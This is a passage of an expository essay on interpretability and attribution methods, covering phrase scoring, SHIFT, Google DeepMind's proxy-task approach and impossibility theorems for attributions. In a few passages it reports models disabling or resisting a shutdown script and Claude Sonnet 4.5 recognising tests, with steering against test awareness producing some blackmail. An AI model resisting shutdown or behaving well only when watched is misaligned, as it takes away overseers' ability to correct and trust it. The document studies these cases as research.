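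The second requirement is context independence. A phrase *p* must get the same score in any two sentences *x* and *x̃* that contain it, so φ(*p*, *x*) = φ(*p*, *x̃*). Jin and colleagues want this because they measure the effect of combining two phrases as a surplus, the score of the combination minus the scores of its parts. In the example, the surplus is −3 − (2 − 1) = −4, so combining the words has a strongly negative effect. Occlusion gives −2 to "interesting" and −5 to "not", which makes the surplus −3 − (−7) = +4. The sign is wrong because each word's occlusion score already includes the interaction, so the calculation subtracts it twice.

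### Why CD and ACD fail the second requirement

ACD takes its scores from an earlier method, contextual decomposition (CD), which Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) introduced in *Beyond Word Importance*. They designed it for LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word and update a running memory. CD splits every internal signal into a part β that comes from the phrase alone and a part γ that involves the other words. This is easy where the network adds signals, but harder where it applies a non-linear function σ to them. Leaving out constant terms, CD's rule for the phrase's new part is

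β′ = ½[σ(β + γ) − σ(γ)] + ½[σ(β) − σ(0)].

This is the Shapley value of β in a game with two players, β and γ. Since γ appears in the formula, the phrase's score depends on the words around it. Suppose σ is ReLU and β = 2. Then the same phrase gets β′ = 2 if γ = 0, but β′ = 1 if γ = −3.

ACD uses σ(β) by itself, which removes this problem, but the context still affects the result through the biases, which are constants that network layers add. ACD divides each bias between the phrase and the other words in proportion to the size of their signals. A phrase with a signal of 2 gets half the bias if the other words' signal is also 2, but only a quarter if their signal is 6.

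Murdoch and colleagues had themselves complained that earlier methods produced word scores that included information about the whole document. CD reduced this problem enough to be useful, but did not remove it. In "used to be my favorite", CD scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while the older methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. Murdoch and colleagues then collected reviews in which a long passage disagreed with the overall verdict, and measured how well each method separated positive passages from negative ones on a scale from 0 to 1. CD scored 0.74 and the next-best method 0.61. Integrated gradients scored 0.33 and gave negative scores to 87% of the positive passages.

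Singh and colleagues also ran a task test. They damaged a network by shuffling some of its weights, showed eleven graduate students explanations of predictions by the damaged and undamaged versions, and asked which version was more accurate. On film reviews, the students beat chance only with CD or ACD, and ACD did significantly better than integrated gradients and occlusion. On photographs, they beat chance only with ACD, though its lead over the other methods was not statistically significant (*p*-values between 0.07 and 0.15). So CD and ACD helped people judge the film-review model despite failing context independence, while integrated gradients did not, despite satisfying all six axioms in the previous section. The sample was small, but the result counts against choosing tools by axioms alone.

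### Sampling and occlusion

Jin and colleagues' remedy is to average over many possible contexts. They define the *N*-context independent importance of *p* as

φ(*p*) = E[*s*(*x*₋δ; *x̂*δ) − *s*(*x*₋δ \ *p*; *x̂*δ)],

where *s* is the classifier's score, *x*₋δ is the sentence without the *N* words around *p*, *x̂*δ is a random replacement for those words, and "\ *p*" means that *p* is blanked out. E is the average over replacements.

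The sampling and occlusion algorithm (SOC) estimates this average. To score "very" in "The film is very interesting" with one word of context on each side, it works as follows:

1. Remove the neighbours, "is" and "interesting".
2. Ask a language model, trained on the same texts as the classifier, to fill the gaps. It might produce "The film was very dull".
3. Run the classifier on this sentence, then again with "very" blanked out, and subtract the second score from the first.
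4. Repeat with new neighbours and average the differences.

In their experiments, Jin and colleagues replaced 10 words and drew 20 samples. They also used sampling to repair CD. Their sampling and contextual decomposition algorithm (SCD) averages over sampled values of γ at each non-linear step, instead of using the γ of the actual sentence.

Neither algorithm fully meets the requirement that motivated it. In a 30-word sentence, most words lie outside the window, and they still affect both the classifier and the language model's suggestions. The score is independent of context only if the window covers the whole sentence. Jin and colleagues found that the results stopped improving once the window was fairly large, which suggests that distant words seldom matter much. Even a perfect average, though, describes a phrase in its typical contexts, which is different from describing it alone. For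 example, if reviewers nearly always wrote "not interesting", SOC could give "interesting" a negative score.

### Can a phrase score be non-additive and still respect completeness?

The completeness axiom fixes the sum of the words' scores but sets no rule for a separate phrase score, so it conflicts with non-additivity only if a group's score must equal the sum of its members' scores. Researchers often impose that extra rule when they want phrase scores from a word-level method. Murdoch and colleagues did so for integrated gradients. (It also holds at the very top of a hierarchy if the sentence's own score is the total change.)

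Context independence is harder to reconcile with completeness. If "interesting" always gets 2 and "not" always gets −1, completeness requires "not interesting" to score 1, but the classifier gives it −3. Fixed word scores can give the right total for every sentence only if the classifier just adds up a score for each word, in which case phrase scores are unnecessary.

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, avoid the conflict by applying completeness to groups. Their method, Archipelago, looks for pairs of features that interact and merges overlapping pairs into groups that share no features. It then sets everything outside a group to the reference input, such as blanks, and measures how far the group alone moves the output from its reference value. "Not" and "interesting" would form one group with a score of −3. If the groups really don't interact, their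 scores sum to the total. These scores are also more strictly context independent than SOC's, because the surroundings are always the same blanks. *H-Sets* (2026), which looks for interacting sets of features in image classifiers, still uses Archipelago for comparison.

Another method, the Shapley–Taylor index, satisfies completeness by scoring the interaction instead of the group. Suppose "bad" and "awful" score −2 each and −3 together. The interaction is +1 because the second word lowers the total by only 1, but a reader could easily mistake a positive score for praise. Tsang and colleagues compared each method's most extreme phrase scores with people's ratings of the same phrases. The correlation was 0.84 for Archipelago, 0.79 for SOC and 0.29 for Shapley–Taylor. Completeness was a poor guide to agreement with people here, since SOC did much better than Shapley–Taylor without satisfying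 it.

SOC satisfies few axioms in general. In *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021) credit it with one axiom out of six, implementation invariance, and credit CD and SCD with none. Their table should be read with some caution, because it also marks SHAP as failing linearity and symmetry, which Shapley values satisfy by Shapley's theorem.

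### What did the phrase do in this sentence?

Suppose the reviewer who wrote "not interesting" asks how the word "interesting" affected the score. Deleting the word would raise the score from −3 to −1, and occlusion's score of −2 describes that effect. A context-independent score of 2 would be a bad answer to this question because it describes the word's effect in other contexts.

Jin and colleagues partly concede the point. They call their method a global explanation, meaning one about the model's average behaviour, and suggest using it alongside other kinds. They argue that the hierarchy restores context as phrases grow. This seems right for a reader who sees the whole hierarchy, but a word's score can mislead when read without it. "Unpredictable" is praise for a plot but a complaint about a car's brakes, and an average over both uses may describe neither. Context independence is therefore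 a reasonable requirement for scores read within a hierarchy, but a doubtful one for a score read on its own.

### Jin and colleagues' evaluations

Jin and colleagues explained two kinds of classifier: LSTMs and BERT, a larger transformer network. They compared word scores with the coefficients of a simple linear model that gives each word a fixed weight, and phrase scores with people's ratings of the phrases. These are the correlations on a standard set of film reviews:

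| Method | BERT, words | BERT, phrases | LSTM, words | LSTM, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Phrase fed to the model alone | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| GradSHAP (additive) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| CD | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| ACD | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| SCD | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| SOC | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

The cleanest comparison is between occlusion and SOC, which differ only in whether they sample contexts. Sampling raised the correlation for phrases from 0.41 to 0.66 on BERT and from 0.49 to 0.56 on the LSTM, which is decent evidence for averaging over contexts. The evidence for non-additivity is much weaker. GradSHAP, which scores a phrase by adding up its words' scores, practically tied with SCD on BERT phrases, while the non-additive CD and ACD came last.

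Both measures are also biased. The linear model gives a word the same weight in every sentence, so comparing scores with those weights favors context independence almost by definition. Comparing scores with people's ratings penalizes an accurate explanation if the classifier gets a phrase wrong.

The simplest way to ignore context is to feed the phrase to the model alone, and on the LSTM this did about as well as SOC for phrases. Jin and colleagues showed why it is risky by training an LSTM to reverse its answers for isolated words while staying just as accurate on whole reviews. The correlations for this simple method fell to −0.38 for words and 0.09 for phrases. SOC and SCD stayed above 0.60 and 0.55. (Archipelago's blanks would be open to a similar trick, if someone trained the model to behave differently on mostly blank texts.)

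Jin and colleagues also asked people to rank explanations by how much they made them trust the model. For BERT, SOC ranked significantly above ACD (*p* < 0.05) and GradSHAP (*p* < 0.001). For an LSTM that identifies relations between people and organisations, SCD ranked significantly above CD and the phrase-alone method (*p* < 10⁻⁶). But greater trust is useful only if the model deserves it, and the subjects didn't have to find out whether it did. Singh and colleagues used a better test when they asked which network was more accurate, because that question had a right answer.

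### A practical use: hate speech

Two of the same researchers soon worked with others to repair hate speech classifiers using SOC. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020) studied classifiers that flagged harmless sentences because they contained words such as "black", "gay" or "Muslim". SOC gave many of these group names high scores as evidence of hate. Kennedy and colleagues therefore added a penalty, α Σ φ(*w*)², to the training objective, where the sum runs over the group names in a text and α sets the penalty's strength. The classifier could reduce the penalty by relying less on the names themselves.

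After training, "muslim" had fallen 1,855 places in the ranking of words by SOC score. This is weak evidence, because the penalty lowered that same score. Better evidence comes from 12,500 *New York Times* articles that mention the groups and presumably contain no hate speech, so any alarm counts as false. The table also shows F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines the share of hateful posts a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are right. The first two columns of numbers use classifiers trained on posts from the social network Gab. The last comes from a replication by Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, which used Twitter posts.

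| Training | F1, Gab | Accuracy, *New York Times* | F1, Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 77.8% | 51.6 |
| Group names deleted | 63.4 | 89.8% | 49.4 |
| Penalty on occlusion scores (α = 0.1) | 64.1 | 89.4% | 69.1 |
| Penalty on SOC scores (α = 1) | 66.7 | 90.1% | 66.4 |

The penalty on SOC scores removed more than half of the false alarms while lowering F1 only slightly, so the scores were good enough to help fix a real flaw. It also gave a higher F1 than deleting the names. Kennedy and colleagues suggest this may be because the classifier could still use a name together with its context. Whether these results support context independence depends on how SOC compares with plain occlusion. On Gab, SOC led occlusion by 2.6 points of F1 at similar accuracy on the news articles, but the standard deviations over ten runs were about 3 points. In the replication, occlusion led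 by 2.7 points on Twitter. Purohit and colleagues also failed to reproduce some of the original figures. On posts from the forum Stormfront, the SOC penalty slightly lowered accuracy on the news articles instead of raising it.

The task doesn't test non-additivity, because the penalty uses only the scores of single words. On this evidence, penalising explanations works, but it isn't clear that the explanations need to satisfy either requirement.

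### Later work on interactions

Researchers have since focused on scale. According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), an earlier framework for computing interaction scores could handle only about 20 input features. *SPEX* (2025) handles about 1,000 by assuming that only a few combinations matter. It measures faithfulness by how well the scores reconstruct a language model's outputs, and on long inputs it beats methods that score features one at a time by up to 20%. Earlier work used hierarchies to display scores, but ProxySPEX assumes that the interactions in the model are themselves hierarchical, which lets it get similar results to SPEX with about a tenth as many runs of the model.

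*CafGa* (2025) lets users choose the groups. Ten people grouped the words of a text in whatever way helped them understand a model's answer, and four expert users then compared these explanations with those from two automatic methods. The experts rated the human-made explanations most helpful in 64% of comparisons. These ratings again measure opinion, and the study did not test whether the explanations helped the experts find a flaw.

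*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) extends contextual decomposition to finding circuits among a transformer's components. It reports that these circuits reproduce the model's behaviour on three standard tasks with fewer components than circuits found by other methods.

Bin Yu, who helped invent both CD and ACD, now asks for stronger evidence than any of these studies provide. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) grade methods on five tiers. To meet the highest, an explanation must suggest an action or experiment whose success researchers then confirm. They give the transformer version of CD and SPEX partial marks at best on the lower tiers and none on the highest. They present iterative random forests, another method Yu helped develop, as the example to follow. Laboratory experiments confirmed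 four of the five genes and gene interactions that it suggested were involved in a heart disease.

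## Why judge a tool by what it lets people do?

Sanchez and Yu reserve their highest tier for explanations that lead to a successful action or experiment. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, wants something similar from tools for language models. In his Alignment Forum post on downstream applications, he worries that an interpretability finding may be illusory, or true but unimportant.

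His example of an illusory insight is a heat map that seems to pick out a bird's eye and beak but looks just as convincing when the network's weights are random. Researchers now know to check for this. But they mostly invent such checks after a new kind of claim has appeared, so for a while nobody knows how to test it.

As an example of an unimportant insight, Marks imagines a researcher who finds that a rounding problem in the language model GPT-2 makes its internal vector for "tough luck" 1.00001 times as large as it should be. The finding is true, but nobody can use it. Importance is harder to judge when the goal is far away. Some neuroscientists hoped their field would lead to a truth serum, but as far as Marks knows, it has produced nothing that works better than alcohol. An outsider can't easily tell whether the field needs only a few more discoveries to produce a truth serum or is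 still far from it.

Marks thinks that a practical application is evidence that an insight is neither illusory nor trivial. A method built on an illusory insight should fail in use, and a trivial insight shouldn't help much with a practical task. He therefore asks researchers to solve a problem, even a toy one, that nobody else can solve. The advantage over checks and axioms is that researchers don't have to guess in advance how the tool might go wrong.

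### Which applications count

Marks defines a downstream application as a task whose goal doesn't refer to interpretability, such as making a model more honest. Finding the circuit for a behaviour doesn't count, because only interpretability could achieve it, so there would be no other method to compare interpretability with.

The method also has to beat methods that don't use interpretability. Suppose a researcher makes a model more honest using its internals and some examples of honest answers. The researcher should compare this method with others, including telling the model to be honest, putting the examples in the prompt, and training the model on the examples.

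Marks distinguishes three kinds of demonstration. In a fair fight, every method works under the same restrictions, which may be artificial. In a no-holds-barred contest, the rivals can do whatever works, including collecting new data. A demonstration in the wild solves a problem that people actually have. Marks asks only for fair fights, because he thinks they provide most of the evidence that an insight is real. The other two kinds also raise the question of which problems are likely to occur, which he thinks arguments about the future can partly answer. In a fair fight, though, the researcher chooses the restrictions, and may choose ones that happen to exclude the best rivals.

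### SHIFT

Marks's own example is SHIFT, which Marks, Rager and colleagues tested on online biographies in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could score perfectly by learning gender. This is like the X-ray problem with a timestamp on every cancer image and no others. The restriction was that nobody could train on labelled biographies of female professors or male nurses.

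SHIFT works as follows:

1. Train a simple classifier on the activations of a language model, in this case the small Pythia-70M.
2. Estimate how much each SAE latent matters to the classifier. If *m* is the classifier's error on a biography, the effect of a latent is *m* with the latent set to zero, minus *m* as it is.
3. Have a person look at the texts on which each important latent is most active, and at the words it makes more likely, and decide whether it has anything to do with the profession.
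4. Set the irrelevant latents to zero.
5. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same data with those latents still at zero.

There are too many latents to switch off one at a time, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects with integrated gradients, using zero as the reference. The inventors of integrated gradients defended it with axioms, but Marks and colleagues used a task to judge the tool they built with it.

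The procedure found 67 important latents, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Before SHIFT, it got the profession right for 61.9% of people, and its answers matched their gender 87.4% of the time. Removing those 55 latents raised accuracy to 88.5% and lowered the match with gender to 54.0%. Retraining then brought the figures to 93.1% and 52.0%. A classifier trained on balanced data, which the restriction ruled out, got 93.0% of professions right.

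The main comparison method was concept bottleneck probing, which classifies a biography only by how closely its activations match a list of chosen concepts. It scored 83.3%. Marks later wrote that it was the only reasonable comparison method the team could think of under the restrictions. When the team repeated the experiment on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, removing latents scored 76.0%, while concept bottleneck probing scored 90.2%. SHIFT scored higher than probing only after retraining, when it reached 95.0%.

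### Deleting the gendered words

Tim Hua then described a much simpler method in *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*. He deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and trained an ordinary classifier on what was left. He also repeated SHIFT with only some of the 55 latents. Ten of the 55 belong to the embedding, the first step in the model, where each vector represents a single token.

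| Method (Pythia-70M) | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT, 55 latents removed | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, only the 10 embedding latents | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| SHIFT, only the other 45 latents | 84% | 58.5% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Gendered words deleted, classifier on layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
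| Gendered words deleted, classifier on layer 4 | 86.5% | not given |

On a different model, Hua got 92.7% from a classifier that used only the embeddings, so the task hardly needs a language model. He concludes that the biographies are too easy to be a good test of SHIFT, but he doesn't claim that SHIFT is a bad method.

Marks accepted the criticism. In his reply, he distinguishes showing that a method works as intended from showing that it beats the best alternative. SHIFT worked as intended, which wasn't guaranteed, since removing the latents might have left enough information about gender for the classifier to relearn it. But it did not beat the best alternative, and Marks thinks people underrate this second point. If SHIFT is only an elaborate way of deleting words, it would also fail on any harder task where word deletion fails, so those tasks wouldn't show that SHIFT is better.

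Suppose SHIFT had a 90% chance of succeeding if SAE latents captured the concept of gender. If nothing simpler could do the task, its chance of succeeding when they didn't might be 10%, so success would be nine times as likely with latents that captured gender. Once we know that deleting words is enough, SHIFT could also succeed with latents that merely detect "she" and "Mrs". If that would happen 80% of the time, the ratio falls from 9 to about 1.1, and the same accuracy figures are almost no evidence about what the latents represent.

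A few details favour SHIFT. The 45 latents beyond the embedding raised accuracy from 61.9% to 84% by themselves, so the method probably does more than detect single words. Marks, however, calls the results without embedding latents very weak evidence that SHIFT would work more generally. Word deletion also needed a good choice of layer, and it did worse than SHIFT on layer 4, which the original experiment used.

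Word deletion also works only if someone already knows that gender is the problem, whereas SHIFT could reveal a shortcut that nobody had noticed. This may be SHIFT's biggest advantage, but the experiment didn't really test it, because the people judging the latents had built the dataset and knew what was wrong with it.

The rival method, word deletion, wasn't new either. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues had already deleted first names and eleven gendered words in *Bias in Bios* (2019), the paper that introduced the biographies. This made their classifiers' accuracy more equal between men and women and barely changed overall accuracy, but some large differences remained. A network could still predict a person's gender from the edited text 68.2% of the time (chance was 50%), partly from words such as "husband" and "mother". The same data may therefore contain a harder test. De-Arteaga and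 colleagues mention physicians and surgeons as similar occupations with very different proportions of women, and word deletion might do worse on a pair like that.

Marks suggests a different task, in which a classifier has to separate a reviewer's opinion from the type of product in Amazon reviews. The task comes from *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which turns SHIFT into an automatic score for SAEs. Researchers still use the biographies of professors and nurses, though. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a faster way to find the relevant latents and compares it with six other classifiers on the biographies. Two of the six are versions of SHIFT, and none deletes the gendered words.

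### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted much the same standard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team used to aim for a complete account of how neural networks work, but now chooses problems it expects to matter for the safety of highly capable AI and measures its progress on proxy tasks.

A proxy task is a task that researchers can measure now and that stands in for a future or harder goal. For example, the team would like to stop future models from behaving differently when they are being tested. It can't experiment on those models, so it would take a present model with this habit and try to suppress it. A proxy task is good if success would really convince the team that it was closer to the goal. (A task can also drift away from its goal, which is why the team wants researchers to keep questioning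 it.)

The team acknowledges that this is very close to Marks's idea but disagrees with him on one point. It thinks success on a downstream task helps show that an insight is true but doesn't show that it is important, so each task needs an explicit link to a larger goal. This seems right, because even if SHIFT had outperformed every other method, someone would still have had to argue that sorting professors from nurses resembles an important problem.

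The team changed its mind mainly because of its own work on SAEs. It spent much of 2024 trying to make SAEs reproduce a model's activations more accurately with fewer active latents. The scores improved, but the team couldn't tell how much the improvement mattered, since no SAE was perfect and nobody knew how much error was acceptable.

The team learned more from testing SAEs on tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built on a few SAE latents would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. They were better at finding things nobody was looking for, such as latents that indicate whether a model has information about a particular person. The team concluded that SAEs were useful but didn't deserve so much of the field's effort, and it made them a lower priority.

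Another project persuaded the team that simple methods deserve to go first. Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer that would shut it down before it had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. They never had to look at its activations. (Other researchers found that some OpenAI coding models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification.)

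These are one team's reflections on its own projects, and nobody has run a controlled comparison of research strategies. The team's experience with SAEs is still fairly strong evidence against relying on internal scores alone, because the team had good reason to want its SAEs to succeed.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Google DeepMind's main example is Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests, so its good behaviour might not carry over to real use.

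Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an attempt to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, both in honeypots (staged temptations) and in longer audits. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, the model's internal representations of ideas like "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training and were active when it read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail.

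The researchers used steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations, or subtracting one, while it runs. They could find a direction for test awareness by comparing the model's activations on two prompts that differ only in whether they call a scenario real or fictional. Hua reports in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that the researchers also tried SAE latents. When steering partly suppressed the awareness, the model mentioned being tested less often and, according to Google DeepMind, misbehaved about 8% of the time. The most effective direction came from a single pair of prompts, and the SAEs did no better despite years of work on them.

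This task suits a white-box tool because the obvious black-box solution, writing more realistic tests, is hard when the model can recognise text written by a language model. But nobody knew the right answer, and the direction might have contained something related to misbehaviour itself, in which case subtracting it could have caused the 8%. Google DeepMind doubts this but agrees that researchers have to check for it. It also notes that several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests and produced no blackmail.

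The 8% does not mean that the model's better scores were mostly an act, either. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the scores also improved in situations that the model could easily have encountered in ordinary use and had no way to recognise as tests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

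### Does elegance predict usefulness?

Marks ends his post with imaginary conversations between Claude Shannon, the inventor of information theory, and the head of AT&T, the company that paid for his research. In them, Shannon justifies his work by saying that it is interesting, that it helps with other questions in information theory, or that it solves problems nobody else can solve. Marks prefers the last answer and thinks interpretability researchers too often give one of the first two.

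A commenter preferred the first. Information theory turned out to be useful far beyond communication, and the commenter thought its elegance was the best predictor of this. If so, there is a case for formal requirements too. The Shapley value's simple axioms are a large part of why people later applied it to pixels and training examples.

Marks replied that a successful application is better evidence of broad usefulness than elegance is. Plenty of elegant mathematics has no use, and if a theory has gone a reasonable time without any application, its elegance is little reason to expect one. He conceded that after enough applications, elegance is better evidence than one more application would be, but he thought the first application counts for more than elegance.

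I find no reason in the Shapley case to overrule him.

 The axioms predicted that people would use Shapley values in new places, but not whether the results would help anyone there.

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post raised the related objection that nobody can foresee the use of the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories. If they had considered only projects likely to be useful within ten years, they might have chosen different ones.

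The team had partly conceded this in the post. It agrees that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and that some researchers should do it, but suspects that too many already do, because they enjoy it. It recommends exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that confirms the finding, even one as simple as predicting what a change to the prompt will do. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the steering work, also finds tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research.

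So the objection is stronger against using tasks to choose projects than against using them to validate tools. Darwin didn't need to foresee any application, but his theory still had to make predictions that could have failed. Someone who relies on a tool to decide whether a model is safe needs evidence about that tool now, even if the research behind it may prove valuable later.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a different complaint, that a method can improve a score without teaching anyone about the model, and that a method can give real insight yet fail to beat simple alternatives. SHIFT is an example of the first problem. Because of the second, losing a task test doesn't refute an explanation, though it does remove one reason to use the tool.

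### What a fair task test needs

The goal used to judge a tool must make sense to someone who has never heard of interpretability. Google DeepMind contrasts two claims about test awareness. One is that an SAE latent affects the model and seems to represent the idea of being tested. The other is that steering with a vector made from test-related prompts increases blackmail. The second claim is better evidence because people can check it without trusting the tool.

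The comparison method must be the strongest that exists, which may not be the strongest the researchers know. As SHIFT shows, this is the hardest condition to meet. The best safeguard is probably to publish the task so that outsiders can try to beat the result. It also helps to choose a problem that ordinary methods can't easily solve. In *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects*, Marks argues that if a fault is visible in a model's outputs, ordinary training will usually fix it better than interpretability can. He expects interpretability to have a better chance when the right data are unavailable, for example when every X-ray with pneumonia comes from one hospital and every X-ray without it comes from another. *Pando*, a 2026 benchmark, applies a similar idea to language models that make decisions by a hidden rule. In some versions, the models never learn to state the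 rule or learn to give a false one, so an investigator can't discover it just by asking.

All methods need equal access to data and to anything else that could give the answer away. SHIFT and word deletion used the same labels, but using word deletion also required knowing that gender was the shortcut. A fair test of SHIFT's ability to discover shortcuts would hide this from everyone, including the people who judge the latents. Equal access can also expose an easy way to find the answer that has little to do with the tool. In one auditing game, researchers with access to a model's training data looked for its hidden goal. Google DeepMind observes that some of the solutions amounted to an elaborate text search.

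Finally, researchers must decide what will count as success, and fix the settings, before they see the results. Hua's figure for word deletion is 93.7% on one layer and 86.5% on another. If someone picks the layer by looking at the balanced test set, they are using labels that the task was supposed to withhold. Picking whichever of several steering directions produces the most blackmail has the same problem. Google DeepMind allows researchers to pick a task after making a finding, which is reasonable while they are exploring. But success on a task chosen to suit a finding is weak evidence for it until the method also succeeds, with the same settings, on a case that played no part in the choice.

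## Can a method satisfy the attribution axioms and still mislead its user?

Users of an attribution often want to know what the model would do if an input changed. A loan applicant who sees a score of −0.3 next to "income" will probably wonder whether earning more would help. The axioms don't cover this question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that when a model is as flexible as a neural network, a method that satisfies two of the axioms, completeness and linearity, can leave the user no better off than guessing. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both.

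### A correct attribution with the wrong sign

Suppose a model with one input feature computes *f*(*x*) = *x*² − *x*, and we want to explain its output at *x* = 1. The reference is a distribution that gives +0.8 and −0.8 equal weight. The slope at *x* = 1 is 2*x* − 1 = +1, so raising *x* raises the output, for example from 0 to 0.11 when *x* goes from 1 to 1.1.

Completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at *x* = 1 minus the average output over the reference. The reference outputs are −0.16 at *x* = 0.8 and 1.44 at *x* = −0.8, so their average is 0.64. The output at *x* = 1 is 0, so the attribution is 0 − 0.64 = −0.64. Every complete method must give this number because there is only one feature.

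Someone who took −0.64 as a reason to lower *x* would make things worse, since the output at 0.9 is −0.09. The attribution is still correct, because the output at 1 is 0.64 below the reference average. It misleads the user because completeness compares the input with the reference, which may be far away, while the user was asking about nearby inputs.

A score of zero can mislead too. If the reference is the single point 0, the output is 0 at both the reference and the input, so *x* scores zero even though the slope at 1 is +1. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) lists, as one of the usual readings of an attribution, that a feature with a score of zero can change arbitrarily without affecting the prediction. That reading is wrong here because a small change in *x* from 1 changes the output.

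### The user's question as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. They fix the input, the feature, and the range of changes that the user cares about, say *x* between 0.9 and 1.1. Raising the feature within this range raises the output of some models and lowers that of others. The user sees the attributions and answers "raises" or "lowers" by some rule. The rule could be to go by the sign of the feature's attribution, or it could be much more complicated, or partly random.

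If "raises" is the positive answer, the rule's true positive rate is its lowest probability of answering "raises" across all models for which that answer is correct. Its true negative rate is defined the same way for "lowers". Both rates are worst-case guarantees, whereas a medical test's rates are averages over patients.

A user who ignores the attributions and answers "raises" with probability *p* has a true positive rate of *p* and a true negative rate of 1 − *p*. These sum to 1. The theorem is that if the class of possible models is rich enough, every rule based on a complete and linear attribution has

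true positive rate + true negative rate ≤ 1.

A rule can have a guaranteed true positive rate of 90%, but then its guaranteed true negative rate is at most 10%. The user could get the same guarantee by answering "raises" nine times out of ten without looking at anything.

Bilodeau and colleagues define linearity more narrowly than Sundararajan and colleagues, whose axiom concerns weighted sums of whole networks. The narrower version applies only to models that are sums of one-feature functions, such as *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂), and requires the first feature's attribution to be the same as if *f*₁ were the entire model.

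A method that satisfies the broader axiom along with completeness and sensitivity (b) satisfies the narrower one automatically. Its attributions for the sum are the attributions for *f*₁ plus those for *f*₂, and *f*₂ gives the first feature nothing. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove the remaining step, which is that completeness and sensitivity (b) completely determine the attributions for a model that uses only one feature. So the theorem applies to integrated gradients and to every other average over direct routes. (Lundberg and Lee's original definition of SHAP can break the narrower rule when features are correlated, as it did when it gave credit to the scanner's grain. It still gives −0.64 in the example above, where there is nothing to be correlated with.)

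The theorem rules out a guarantee about the model's behaviour near the input. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, misread it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but integrated gradients have both properties.

### Why no rule can do better

The proof changes the model far from the input, outside the region the user is examining. The model still follows the curve *x*² − *x* from 0.8 upwards, but its output at −0.8 can be any number *c*. The average over the reference is then (*c* − 0.16)/2, so the attribution at *x* = 1 is 0.08 − *c*/2. This is −0.64, as before, when *c* = 1.44, and +0.64 when *c* = −1.12. By choosing *c*, we can produce any attribution without changing the model's behaviour near the input.

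The same trick works in the other direction. Let *g* be a model that equals 1 − *x* from 0.8 upwards and follows a gentler line, with slope −0.55, below that. Here are the two models side by side:

| | *f*(*x*) = *x*² − *x* | *g* |
|---|---|---|
| Output at −0.8 | 1.44 | 1.08 |
| Output at 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.20 |
| Average over the reference | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Output at 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution at 1 | −0.64 | −0.64 |
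| Slope at 1 | +1 | −1 |

A user who sees the output and the attribution can't tell *f* from *g*, so any rule they use gives the answer "raises" with the same probability *q* for both. The right answer is "raises" for *f* and "lowers" for *g*, so the true positive rate is at most *q* and the true negative rate is at most 1 − *q*. Their sum is therefore at most 1.

For models with many features, the proof uses sums of one-feature functions. Linearity reduces each feature to the one-feature case above. If the two models differ only in one feature's function, the other features' attributions are identical and can't help distinguish the models.

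The argument requires a class containing models that can change slope between the range of interest and the reference, and a reference that puts some weight outside that range. Neural networks easily meet the first condition, since a small ReLU network can compute *g* exactly. If the reference were the single point 0.99, the attribution in the example would be 0 − (−0.0099) = +0.0099, which has the right sign. A nearby reference therefore partly avoids the problem, but most pictures are far from the black image that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend as a reference.

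### Why the plain gradient does better here

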